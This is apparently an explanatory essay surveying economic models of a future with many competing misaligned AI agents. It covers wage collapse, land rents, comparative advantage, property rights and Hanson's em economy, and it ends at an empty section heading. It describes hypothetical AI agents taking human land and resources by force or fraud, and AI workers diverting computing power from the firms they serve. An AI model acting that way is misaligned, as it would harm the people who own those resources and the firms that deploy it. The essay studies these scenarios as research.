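# Economic models of a future with many competing, misaligned AI agents

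## What these models ask and what they assume

Researchers use economic models of a multipolar AI future to study what would happen to people if many AI agents that do not share human values worked, traded, owned property and competed for the same resources. An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act, trade or hold resources with little supervision. Most of the modellers are economists, and they take their tools from the study of labour markets, crime, war and evolution. They also rely heavily on comparisons with retirees, bandits, conquered peoples, oil states and horses.

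### One AI or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the first part of that chapter, defines these as scenarios in which no single agent takes over the world. The opposite is a singleton, which *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) describes as a single superintelligent AI that dominates the planet.

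With a singleton, nearly everything depends on what the one AI wants. Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models this case with a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. If one AI is stronger than each individual human, the only stable outcome is that it takes all the resources, unless it is satisfied with less. With many AIs, the outcome also depends on how they interact, so a multipolar future is not safer by definition. The AIs might outbid people for land, restrain each other from robbing them, or band together and act much like a single AI.

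Bostrom's own predictions assume that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that regulation is light and that property rights are strong. Under these conditions, wages fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what keeps a human alive. Owners of capital receive all the income, which is enormous, and people who own nothing depend on charity or redistribution. He also argues that if every newcomer, human or digital, draws on a common pool of resources at birth, the population grows until the pool runs short, because the kinds that reproduce most come to dominate. Software copies itself far faster than people have children, so this could happen soon. Making parents pay for their own offspring would prevent it. Of Bostrom's assumptions, I think strong property rights matter most to how human owners fare.

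### Agents whose goals nobody knows

A misaligned AI is an AI agent whose goals give no weight, or too little, to human welfare. It need not be hostile. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the pure case of zero weight. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, lets the weight α lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so that

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × its own goal output + α × the human payoff.

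Some invented numbers show why "too little" belongs in the definition. Suppose an AI can take all the water in a valley, which gives it 100 units of goal output and people nothing, or share the water, which gives it 90 and people 40. At α = 0.2 the two plans tie at 80, and with any higher weight the AI shares. Now make the AI ten times as productive, so that the plans yield it 1,000 and 900, while people still gain 40 from sharing. The tie moves to about α = 0.71. A degree of care that was enough for the weaker AI is too little for the stronger one. (The exact figures depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs, as Mohseni warns.)

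Thompson argues that we can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing what it wants, because it will economize whatever its goal is. An AI bent on making paperclips needs zinc, which it can buy or steal. It will choose the cheaper option, because waste leaves it with fewer paperclips. The same holds for an AI that needs zinc for some other goal. The modeller therefore has to know the costs of buying and stealing, but not the AI's final goal. The argument also doesn't need a theory of machine minds. Mohseni infers preferences from what AI systems reliably do, and Thompson points out that economists have already applied their methods to ants, termites and birds.

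I think this supports claims about direction fairly well, such as that a competent agent will steal less if theft becomes less worthwhile, but it supports claims about amounts much less well. Amounts depend on things like how long an agent is willing to wait or how much zinc would satisfy it, which are part of the goal we don't know.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise the more basic worry that economists cannot simply relabel existing models of humans as models of AI. They grant that language models behave like textbook economic agents in several experiments, but they cite other work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences at all. They also report that GPT-4 Turbo, the top model of 2024 on one test of strategic reasoning, scored only 33% better than guessing. I would put little weight on that figure now, because far stronger models have since replaced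 GPT-4 Turbo. Their other points have aged better. Developers cannot be sure which goal a trained system is optimizing, and a slight difference between AI and human behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another.

### Four things people live on

Human welfare in these models depends on wages, property income (income from land, shares or other assets), safety from predation (the taking of resources by force or fraud) and influence over the state. A household that needs $20,000 a year to survive might earn $40,000 in wages and $6,000 from shares. If machines push its wages down to $10,000, it is $4,000 short. A larger shareholding or a state benefit would close the gap, but a fraudster who emptied the share account would open it again.

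The mechanisms in the literature act on different parts of that budget:

- Machine workers that anyone can copy cheaply act on wages, and by bidding up the rent of land they can raise some people's property income at the same time.
- Life as a property owner among far more capable agents depends on whether the law that protects owners lasts.
- An AI's choice between trading and stealing bears on predation, as do collusion among AIs and war.
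- AI agents that work for a firm while pursuing aims of their own cut into its profits, and they can lower wages too.
- Governments and firms that no longer need people's work have less reason to listen to them, which affects the fourth channel directly and the other three through it, since the state enforces property and pays benefits.

Unlike the other models, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies selection among machines. People own every firm and all the electricity, but their consumption still falls to zero because machines that mostly build more machines crowd out the others.

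Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the point about the state with a joke in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015). He wrote that if the horses that tractors replaced had been able to vote, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

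### Five ideas the models use

An *equilibrium* is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour, given what the others do. Suppose two AI agents hold 10 units of goods each, and each can spend 2 on weapons. An armed agent takes 5 from an unarmed neighbour, while two armed neighbours leave each other alone. If neither arms, both keep 10. But arming pays if the neighbour is unarmed (13 instead of 10), and it pays if the neighbour is armed (8 instead of 5). So both arm and end up with 8 instead of 10. An equilibrium is a prediction of where behaviour settles, and that outcome can be bad for every agent. There may also be more than one equilibrium. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies AI agents that divert computing power from the firms they work for, and finds that low diversion and high diversion can each be an equilibrium of the same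 economy.

A *scarce factor* is an input whose supply nobody can expand. Land is the usual example, and several models treat energy the same way. Suppose a region has 100 units of electricity a day, and households buy them all at $1 each. Then AI firms arrive that will pay up to $4 a unit. Because the supply is fixed, the price rises to $4. Households keep only the units for which they will pay that much, and the power station's owner takes in $400 a day instead of $100.

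*Subsistence income* is the income a person needs to stay alive at current prices, so a wage that stays the same can fall below subsistence when prices rise. Someone who needs 5 units of electricity and $15 of food a day can live on $20 a day before the AI firms arrive, when electricity costs $1 a unit. If it costs $4 a unit afterwards, she needs $35.

The *discount factor*, usually written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payment of $100 next year is worth $90 today. An orchard that yields 10 every year, starting now, is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is 100 for an agent with δ = 0.9 and only 20 for an agent with δ = 0.5. If each is offered 60 to cut the orchard down for timber, only the impatient agent accepts. Several arguments about whether a powerful AI would strip people of everything center on the same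 choice, with people in place of the orchard.

The *first welfare theorem* states that when a competitive market is in equilibrium, no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. The theorem requires that buyers and sellers be too small to move prices, that everything that matters to anyone have a price (including harm to bystanders), and that buyers know what they are buying. It does not require people to be unselfish or, as Ely and Szentes stress, machines to be aligned. In their model, the theorem holds if buyers can read exactly what a machine's software will do and fails if they cannot.

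Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't determine who gets what. Suppose Ann owns ten loaves and wants them all, and Ben owns nothing that Ann would accept in exchange. Ben starves, but the outcome is efficient because any loaf for Ben is one fewer for Ann. Leontief had this in mind when he wrote that the market had "efficiently eliminated" the horse from agriculture. Under the second welfare theorem, which Hadfield and Koh discuss alongside the first, society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting markets run. That helps Ben only if someone is able and willing to redistribute.

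### A short history of a small literature

Leontief's 1983 chapter is a useful starting point, though he wrote about machines as tools, not as agents with aims. He expected computers to replace mental labor as engines had replaced physical labor. Lower wages could delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller oat rations for horses could have delayed their replacement by tractors, but only for a while, because neither wages nor rations can fall without limit. He proposed shorter working hours and income from outside the market. From the 1990s on, the economist Robin Hanson wrote about economies in which software copies of human brains do most of the work. He later argued that people could live among such agents if all sides shared a system of law. *Superintelligence 17* calls him perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that many AIs are more likely than one. Bostrom's 2014 chapter brought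 the question to more readers.

Formal models came later. In January 2018, Anton Korinek presented *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, in which humans and machines are two kinds of entity that compete for the same scarce factor. Ely and Szentes followed in 2023 with the first version of their selection model, and Thompson in 2025. Several more appeared in 2026. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which much more powerful agents bring the weaker ones no economic benefit. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether a habit of sharing with humans can survive among AI agents that compete to expand, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes up a similar question for human and AI populations that evolve together. The papers by Pinter and Mohseni date from the autumn of 2026. The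 literature is still very small. Naudé complained in 2022 that economists had neglected existential risk from AI, and Thompson writes that most of their work on it since then weighs economic growth against that risk and assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would do harm. Many of the models are working papers that few people have had time to check, so a striking result often rests on one set of assumptions that one or two people chose.

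### What a comparison can show

Because there is so little theory and no data from the future, these papers rely heavily on comparisons. Thompson opens with Viking raiders and feudal lords. Chassang draws on bacterial colonies and counter-insurgency, and Mohseni on mitochondria, which still live inside cells after transferring most of their genes to the host.

A comparison can suggest a mechanism that researchers might not otherwise have thought to model. Thompson's idea that weak producers might get a strong AI to pay in advance comes from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. A comparison can also show that an outcome is possible. Leontief used the horse this way, as a counterexample to the claim that a worker who loses one job can always find another.

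A historical analogy cannot supply a probability, because there is no known population of similar events to count. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 17*, one participant reasons that horses lost 95% of their jobs to machines and that people will therefore lose at least as large a share. But Leontief's chapter also gives the case of human workers, whose real wages rose for 200 years while machines spread. Reasoning from that case would lead one to predict rising pay.

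The comparison with horses is a reasonable guide to what can happen to wages but a poor one to the rest of a household's budget, because horses owned no shares, had no votes, and had only their work to live on. AI agents also differ from every human party in the historical record. For instance, Hadfield and Koh discuss the possibility that agents might be able to read each other's source code before they make a deal. Using any of these comparisons well requires finding the feature that produced the original outcome and asking whether AI agents would have it.

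## Wages, trade and land when machines can be copied

Bostrom's prediction that wages would fall to about the price of a machine substitute follows from competition. No firm will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, and if a machine earned more than it cost, owners would make more copies until it no longer did. A worker could then live on her wages only if her living costs were no higher than the cost of the machine.

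### A wage tied to the machine's upkeep

Suppose the machine needs 0.5 units of land for the solar panels that power it, a person needs 2 units to grow her food, and neither needs anything else. If a unit of land rents for r, a job the machine can do pays 0.5r and her food costs 2r, so a person without property falls short by 1.5r. At a rent of $1,000 a year, she earns $500 and needs $2,000. If an economic boom raises the rent to $10,000, she earns $5,000 but needs $20,000. Growth can't close the gap because it raises the rent on the land she needs.

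Any one of three changes would let her survive. If she owned 1.5 units of land, the rent on it would cover the gap exactly, whatever the rent was. If a new crop could feed her from 0.4 units, she would be cheaper to keep than the machine. The third change is a large enough cost that applies only to machines, such as chips. If the chips for one machine cost c a year, the wage becomes 0.5r + c, and she can live on it whenever c is at least 1.5r. If a unit of land rents for $1,000 a year and chips cost $10,000 a year, she earns $10,500, about five times what she needs. If chips cost $500, she earns $1,000, half of what she needs. Much of the disagreement about wages after advanced AI is about how large c will be compared with r.

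This argument was already appearing on economics blogs fifteen years ago. In a post on Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan described a conversation in which he and Robin Hanson agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but that humans would live well off their land, capital and robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the optimist Julian Simon and the pessimist Thomas Malthus. One reader replied that wages would fall to the cost of running a robot, which is probably less than the cost of keeping a human alive. Another replied that land rents would rise enormously, so only people who owned enough land would be safe. Together, these comments correspond to the 0.5r and 2r in the example.

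### Why wages could rise for a long time first

The two-century rise in real wages looks like strong evidence against all this. Hanson had an answer to it in the 1990s. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a growth model in which the same falling price of computers first raises wages and later sinks them. The full version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from the production function

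Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost too much to build, all labour is human. The wage is then a fixed multiple of output per worker, so cheaper computers help workers by making the economy more productive. Once computers become cheap enough, investors can put money either into ordinary computers or into machines that replace workers, and they do both until the returns are equal. From then on the wage follows the price of computers down.

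Hanson's example sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. Growth before the switch is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

After the switch, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from a slowly growing human population to machines whose price is collapsing:

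(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

The economy used to double every 16 years and now doubles every 18 months, while the wage halves every two years.

Take the earlier household with $40,000 in wages, $6,000 from shares and needs of $20,000 a year. On Hanson's figures the wages are down to $20,000 after two years and $10,000 after four. But by then the economy is six times as large, and if the household has kept its fraction of the capital stock, its shares bring in about $36,000. Its total income is back where it began. After six years it has $5,000 from wages and nearly $90,000 from shares. The neighbours who had the same wages and no shares fell below subsistence early in the third year. (Keeping a fixed fraction of a capital stock that grows by 45% a year means reinvesting a great deal, so the household could not have spent everything its shares earned.)

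The switch is gradual in a second version of Hanson's model, which ranks all jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Machines take over the jobs with the smallest advantage first. If the advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years, with output per person growing 22% a year over that time. Wages could still rise with the economy after the switch, because some customers may insist on a human waiter or nurse for status. This happens if such services keep 5% of output going to human labour, though the economy then takes 27 months to double instead of 18.

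The model leaves out land, so food and housing never become more expensive, and it assumes that the supply of machines adjusts instantly to demand. Hanson also cited his own projection from past growth, with wide uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. That hasn't happened, which counts against the date far more than against the mechanism, because the mechanism begins to work only when machines are cheap substitutes for most labour.

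Korinek and Donghyun Suh later built a model around the question of timing. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation advances slowly enough and there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, no harder tasks are left for people.

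### Capital can grow to match the machines, but land can't

The effect on wages depends on what the machines have to work with. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start with an economy that has only capital and labour, where machines are perfect substitutes for workers. If output is √(capital × labour), then 100 units of capital and 100 workers produce 100, and each worker earns 0.50. Adding 21 machines raises output to 110 but lowers the wage to about 0.45, because each worker has less capital to work with. The workers lose 4.5 in total and the owners of capital gain 5. For a very small addition of machine labour, the loss and the gain are exactly equal, so the owners' gain comes entirely out of existing wages.

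These are the short-run effects. Capital earns more than before, so investors build more of it, and the wage returns to 0.50 when capital reaches 121 units. Workers get a shrinking share of a growing economy, but their absolute income ends up no lower. Korinek and Stiglitz call this outcome not too bad, as long as people don't mind about relative income.

The result changes if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. As machines and capital multiply, the growing number of producers bids up the price of land. Real wages fall, and landowners collect the gains. This can happen even if factories need no land, because workers need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where rich owners take the homes near the centre, and workers move to the edge and spend more time commuting.

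They also point out that this problem is unusually easy to fix with a tax. Taxing wages or machines discourages work or investment, but taxing the rent of land doesn't reduce the amount of land. A government could tax away part of the landowners' windfall, give it to workers, and leave everybody better off than they would be without the machines. The economic argument is hard to fault. A later section considers whether any government would still do this once it no longer needed its workers.

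### Two populations on one piece of land

Korinek's own model goes further and treats people and machines symmetrically. In ordinary economics people consume and machines are investment goods. In Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, both are entities that absorb spending, supply work and multiply. "Absorb" covers groceries for a family and electricity for a server. The numbers of each type change according to a law of motion,

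N′ = G(·) × N,

where N is the number now, N′ the number in the next period, and G a growth factor that depends on what each entity absorbs. If G is 1, the population holds steady. A version for people in Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, makes G fall in proportion when income drops below subsistence. With no other source of growth, 1,000 people who can afford 80% of what they need become 800.

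People and machines both produce using a fixed factor T, such as land or energy, and together they absorb everything the economy makes. The *absorption frontier* is the set of combinations of people and machines that T can support permanently without waste.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that output is the square root of the product of land, T, and the number of workers, human or machine. T is 1, numbers are in millions, and each person needs 1 unit of output to survive. Without machines, the land supports 1 million people, who get half their income from wages and half from rent. Now suppose a machine does the same work as a person and needs 0.6 units. The first machine would add only 0.5 to output, so every machine reduces the number of people the land can support. If a machine needs only 0.25 units, the first one adds twice what it needs, and people are better off having some machines.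 The general condition in Korinek's January slides is that machines can help people when (1 − α) × A_m/s_m is greater than A_h/s_h. Here A is the productivity of a machine or a human, s is what each needs to survive, and α is the share of output that goes to the fixed factor.

That machines *can* help does not mean they will. With machines that need 0.25 units, the outcome depends on who owns the land:

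| Who owns the land | People (millions) | Machines (millions) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines exist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| People | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.0 |
| Half people, half machines | 0.93 | 8.72 | 3.1 |
| Machines | 0 | 16.00 | 4.0 |

When people own all the land, the human population grows by a third. The wage is only a quarter of subsistence, and rent supplies the rest. Machines get only their upkeep, and Korinek describes them as "emancipated but broke". When machines own half the land, there are fewer people than before machines existed. When machines own all of it, the economy is at its largest but there are no people.

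Korinek uses this last case, the machine-only economy, to argue against the common belief that firms will always need human customers. Machines buy electricity, chips and repairs from one another, which creates enough demand without people. The table also shows that total output is a poor measure of human welfare here, since output rises fastest on the path where people disappear.

People could lose the land through the market, because machines are more productive or more patient and gradually buy it up. They could also lose it to trickery by much cleverer agents, or to force. The machines wouldn't need to be conscious to do any of this, just as a computer virus absorbs resources without being conscious.

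Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, both the human wage and the human population go to zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they always own all the property. They also survive if AI has no use for the scarce resources that human consumption depends on, as might happen if it ran on sunlight in deserts where nothing grows. Finally, they survive if AI needs some good that can't be produced without human labour. The first exception fails if AI agents can hold property, and the third is hard to rely on once machines can do every job. The second looks the sturdiest, but it depends on geography and engineering, and AI agents would have no reason to stay in the desert if farmland suited them better.

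The weakest assumption is that people have more children whenever they can afford to, which isn't true in rich countries. If people in the example owned all the land and their population stayed at 1 million, the gain would raise their incomes to 25% above subsistence. This objection weakens the case for Malthusian growth more than the case for Malthusian decline. As Korinek and Stiglitz note, the population can fall without anyone starving if more and more couples decide against having children because of the price of a home and an education. They add that the early stages would look like ordinary progress, because AI would mostly need things like silicon that people hardly use, and that better technology might keep easing the limits on energy.

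Korinek suggested in 2018, on thin evidence, that such a race might already be under way. He pointed to rising wages for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley. In his 2019 slides, he relabelled investment as machine absorption, which came to 18% of US output in 2018. But new servers and factories mostly end up producing things for people, so by relabelling investment he assumed what he was trying to show.

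### Benefits, reservations and better crops

Korinek lists three policies for such a race: a subsistence income, a "human reservation", and steering technology. Each would have to fill the gap in the land example, where a cash benefit of $1,500 is enough when land rents for $1,000 but covers only a tenth of the gap when land rents for $10,000. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want the payment adjusted regularly to keep up with the prices of scarce factors.

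The reservation avoids the adjustment by giving people the factor itself. If each person holds 2 units of land that she may not sell, rising rents can't reduce her food supply. The ban on selling is essential. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted to sell, because they may be less patient than AI agents and because the agents can earn more from the land and so will outbid any human buyer. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a yearly amount of it. In the example, reserving 2 units to feed one person means forgoing four machines that the land could power, each of which does a person's job.

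Steering technology means changing the needs. Research on crops could bring the 2 units down towards 0.5, and governments could favour inventions that make workers more useful over inventions that replace them. This is the only one of the policies that doesn't require someone to keep enforcing a transfer against the interests of the strongest bidders, but it offers the least security, because technological progress also keeps lowering what the machine needs. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that anyone could stop AI research before it reaches the danger point.

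### What comparative advantage guarantees

The best-known reply to all this is the two-century-old idea of comparative advantage. A person who is worse than an AI at everything can still gain by trading with it, because the person can make some things while giving up less of other goods than the AI would.

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 50 units of food in an hour, and a person can make 1 design or 2 units of food. The AI gives up 2 designs for every unit of food it grows, while the person gives up only half a design. If she spends an hour growing 2 units of food and sells them to the AI, she saves it 4 designs and gives up 1 herself. That leaves 3 designs for them to split, and both are better off at any price between 1 and 4 designs for the 2 units.

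The surplus is 3 designs, which the AI can make in 1.8 minutes, so it disappears if instructing her, checking the food and collecting it take the AI longer than that. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks, it still gives up 2 designs for each unit of food it makes, and the surplus is still 3 designs, but it now makes 3 designs in about 11 seconds. If each deal takes a minute of its time, trading with her is worthwhile for the slower AI but not for the faster one. A wider gap in ability doesn't weaken the principle, but it makes the same small frictions more important.

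Even with no frictions, the argument is compatible with starvation. It compares trading with not trading, for a given set of people who already have what they need to work. It doesn't compare her earnings with the cost of food and rent. In the land example, she has a job at 0.5r, which is better than having none, but she can't live on it.

The textbook case doesn't show this because it is about countries. When Portugal sells wine to England, both keep their land whatever the terms of trade, but a tenant farmer can lose hers. Say she grows 20 units of food a day on a rented plot, eats 8 and pays 10 in rent. If an AI agent could make the plot yield 60 and offers the landlord 40, she can't match the offer and has to leave, even though she and the agent would both have gained from trade. So the arguments from land and from comparative advantage are both valid. Comparative advantage determines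 which work she should do if she can stay, which depends on the price of land.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to be lethal, makes the same point in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024). He notes that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but that their labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land. The settlers took the land by force rather than outbidding anyone for it, so his example also involves predation, which is covered in its own section below. Matthew Barnett considers only peaceful markets in *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. He argues that if AI workers multiply faster than land and other inputs, each additional worker adds less output than the last, and that comparative advantage sets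 no floor under the resulting wage.

### Whether computing power stays scarce

The economist and blogger Noah Smith is the most prominent defender of the hopeful view. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post he republished in 2026 with clarifications, he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that people could still keep well-paid jobs if some limit applies to AI and not to them. He suggests computing power as that limit, since human brains don't use any.

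In his example, a gigaflop of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor loses $1,000, so the human gets the work. This corresponds to a large c in the land example. Smith concedes that if energy alone limits AI, which corresponds to a small c, its owners may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. As partial precedents, he notes that farms growing for distant buyers take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and that historians think cash crops worsened a famine in India that killed millions in the late 1800s. In the repost, he ends up favouring legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may use.

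Several critics answered the original post. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail in cases so far from those it was made for. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any threshold. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, which responds to a different optimist, points out that people could keep their comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's pay. Smith's clarified position already grants most of this. The remaining dispute is over his claim that AI can never become abundant enough for the argument to fail, because a richer society always finds more valuable uses for it.

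His own numbers show that this claim depends on the AI's time staying valuable elsewhere. The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, so it can do an hour of her work in a fifth of an hour. While its time is worth $2,000 an hour elsewhere, replacing her for an hour costs $400, and she can keep earning $200. If computing power becomes so plentiful that the next best use of the AI's time brings only $100 an hour, replacing her costs $20, and nobody will pay her more than that. She still has her comparative advantage, but she has lost at least 90% of her income. Her pay depends on the value of the least valuable task still worth giving to AI, which great wealth at the top end doesn't automatically raise.

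*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, presents a general model in which wages converge to the value that the computing power needed to do a person's work could produce elsewhere. The model separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, which growth can do without. AI takes over all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reported the more hopeful implication, that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough. The model also implies that labour's share of national income goes to zero.

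In Restrepo's model, however, the wage need not fall. Long-run output is linear in computing power and labour, so the thousandth data centre adds as much as the first. You earn what the computing power needed to do your job would otherwise produce. If that is $30,000 a year, it is still $30,000 when the economy is a hundred times larger. Adding a fixed supply of land to the model, as Korinek does, makes each data centre add less than the one before, so the wage falls. In either model, better software would lower the wage by reducing the computing power your job takes, unless computing power became more valuable at the same rate.

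Wages can also stay high if machines replace people imperfectly. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes economies that can run without workers but where wages still rise as capital grows. One example is an economy with output K + 2√(K × L), where K is capital and L is labour. With one worker and 100 units of capital, the wage is 10 and labour gets 8% of output. With 10,000 units of capital, the wage is 100 and labour gets 1%. People need only contribute something that machines can't contribute in quite the same way, which is a weaker condition than being indispensable.

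Smith's other argument for lasting scarcity is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The argument is weak because the factories have also been producing more computing power per dollar. Korinek and Stiglitz estimated that this figure doubles about every two years and expected the trend to last for decades. Scarce chips can plausibly protect wages for some years while demand exceeds what the factories can produce, but permanent protection seems much less likely if AI agents can build the factories too. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits, though he lists the possible end of that arrangement among his worries. The assumption doesn't hold for misaligned agents that own property themselves.

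### Horses after the tractor

Horses are the standard example of workers that machines replaced despite their comparative advantage. Korinek first illustrates his model with people and horses, two populations that lived in symbiosis for centuries until the tractor came. According to US agricultural counts, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from roughly 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Hanson notes that carriages made horses more useful before cars replaced them, the same order of events as in his model of human wages.

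Smith argues that urban land for stables and the human time needed to look after horses became too expensive, even though calories became cheaper over the period. This fits the land example. A horse could still pull a plough in 1950, but its work was worth less than the cost of keeping it.

The number of horses fell from 25 million to 3 million, or by about 5% a year. A herd whose animals live for some 20 years shrinks at around that rate if nobody breeds replacements, so owners could have caused much of the decline without killing any horses, though they did send many to slaughter. A similar decline among humans would be less brutal because people choose for themselves whether to have children, but it could still happen, since some couples don't have children because they can't afford a home.

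Horses owned nothing and couldn't bargain for a share of the income from tractors. Their pasture belonged to people who could put it to other uses. If each farm horse in 1920 had held secure title to the few acres that fed it, tractors would still have replaced its labor, but it would have kept its source of food for as long as the title held.

### Ants and the cost of a conversation

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin recall the argument that even a vastly superior AI could gain from delegating work to humans, because it has better things to do with its time. This is the usual answer to people who expect an advanced AI to ignore humans for the same reason that humans don't trade with ants. Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument.

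If the answer is right, it is puzzling that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, discusses this in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023). Ants could clean the insides of pipes, guard crops against other insects, or stay out of kitchens in return for a little sugar. Grace argues that the obstacle is communication, since we can't tell ants what we want, and that they couldn't understand or keep a contract. In the terms of the earlier example, trade with ants would create a surplus, but the cost of dealing with them is practically infinite.

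People can't trade with ants because they can't communicate or make agreements with them. But people can talk to AI systems and already make agreements with strangers, which is a good reason to reject the usual comparison between people and ants. This doesn't show that dealing with people would remain worthwhile for AI agents. An agent that can draft a thousand contracts in the hour a person needs to read one might prefer a machine built for the job to a worker it has to wait for. Agents could reduce this problem by leaving the talking to slower and cheaper software.

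Language would also help the ants less with land than with employment. A developer who could negotiate with a colony on his building site might well pay it some sugar to move, because that is easier than poisoning it, but he would not pay it enough to outbid another developer for the plot next door.

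## Living on property among more capable agents

People who live on rents and dividends after machines have taken over their work would still need someone to enforce their property rights. Hanson argued in 2009 that ordinary law could protect such people, even among far more capable agents, and that they should worry more about the law than about the agents' values.

### Choosing a country to retire in

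Hanson asks you to imagine that you have to leave your country and settle in another. You'd want a place where your skills pay well, the things you like are cheap and crime is low. You wouldn't pick a country because its people were short, stupid and sickly, or rank countries by how their citizens answer surveys about values. If you were retiring, demand for your skills would matter much less, but prices and safety would matter as much as before.

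He applies the same standard to immigrants, arguing that a country gains more from capable, law-abiding newcomers than from feeble ones whom the natives can look down on. The newcomers' values matter mainly if they might vote to overturn the law or are unhappy enough to revolt. Parents likewise try to raise law-abiding children. Few people want wild animals around, because an animal can't keep a bargain.

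The same argument applies with AIs in place of the foreigners. While AIs are about as capable as people, law lets both sides trade without fear of robbery. Once AIs are better at everything, people are in the retiree's position. The AIs still need some law among themselves, since otherwise each has to spend heavily on guarding what it owns. If the same law covers human property, an AI that attacks human property weakens a rule that protects its own. Hanson concludes that people can tolerate a wide range of values in AIs and should focus on a law that both sides find good enough.

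He makes an exception for things that get crowded. You might dislike neighbours who love the same hiking trails as you, though he expects this to matter less than peace and productivity. But land gets crowded too, and if AIs bid up its price, a pensioner could lose her home without anyone breaking a law.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson later described one such future in detail in his book *The Age of Em*. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and run as software. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) summarizes the forecast. Ems multiply into the trillions, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, and their wages fall to about what it costs to run them. A typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a person. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, and the economy doubles every month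 or faster.

Ordinary humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Ems could easily buy this land, but Hanson expects them not to bother as long as their cities have energy, raw materials and cooling. He also warns that where robots do all the work, people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

A passage that Caplan quotes from the book explains why ems might leave rich humans alone. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to them. Although ems don't expect to become human, they do expect to retire. After a career that feels like a century or two, an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete, but the em can live on at a slower speed. Slow, elderly ems would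 have the same reasons as humans to want a stable society.

All this is more plausible for ems than for misaligned AI. An em remembers a human childhood, has human friends, and starts out under human law because the person it was copied from lived under it. An AI built from scratch has none of this by default. Hanson himself expects such AIs to bring a more jarring transition, in which arrangements that suit machines are more likely to replace existing ones wholesale. Language models may fall somewhere in between, since they learn from human writing but have no family ties or savings that depend on human institutions.

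### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

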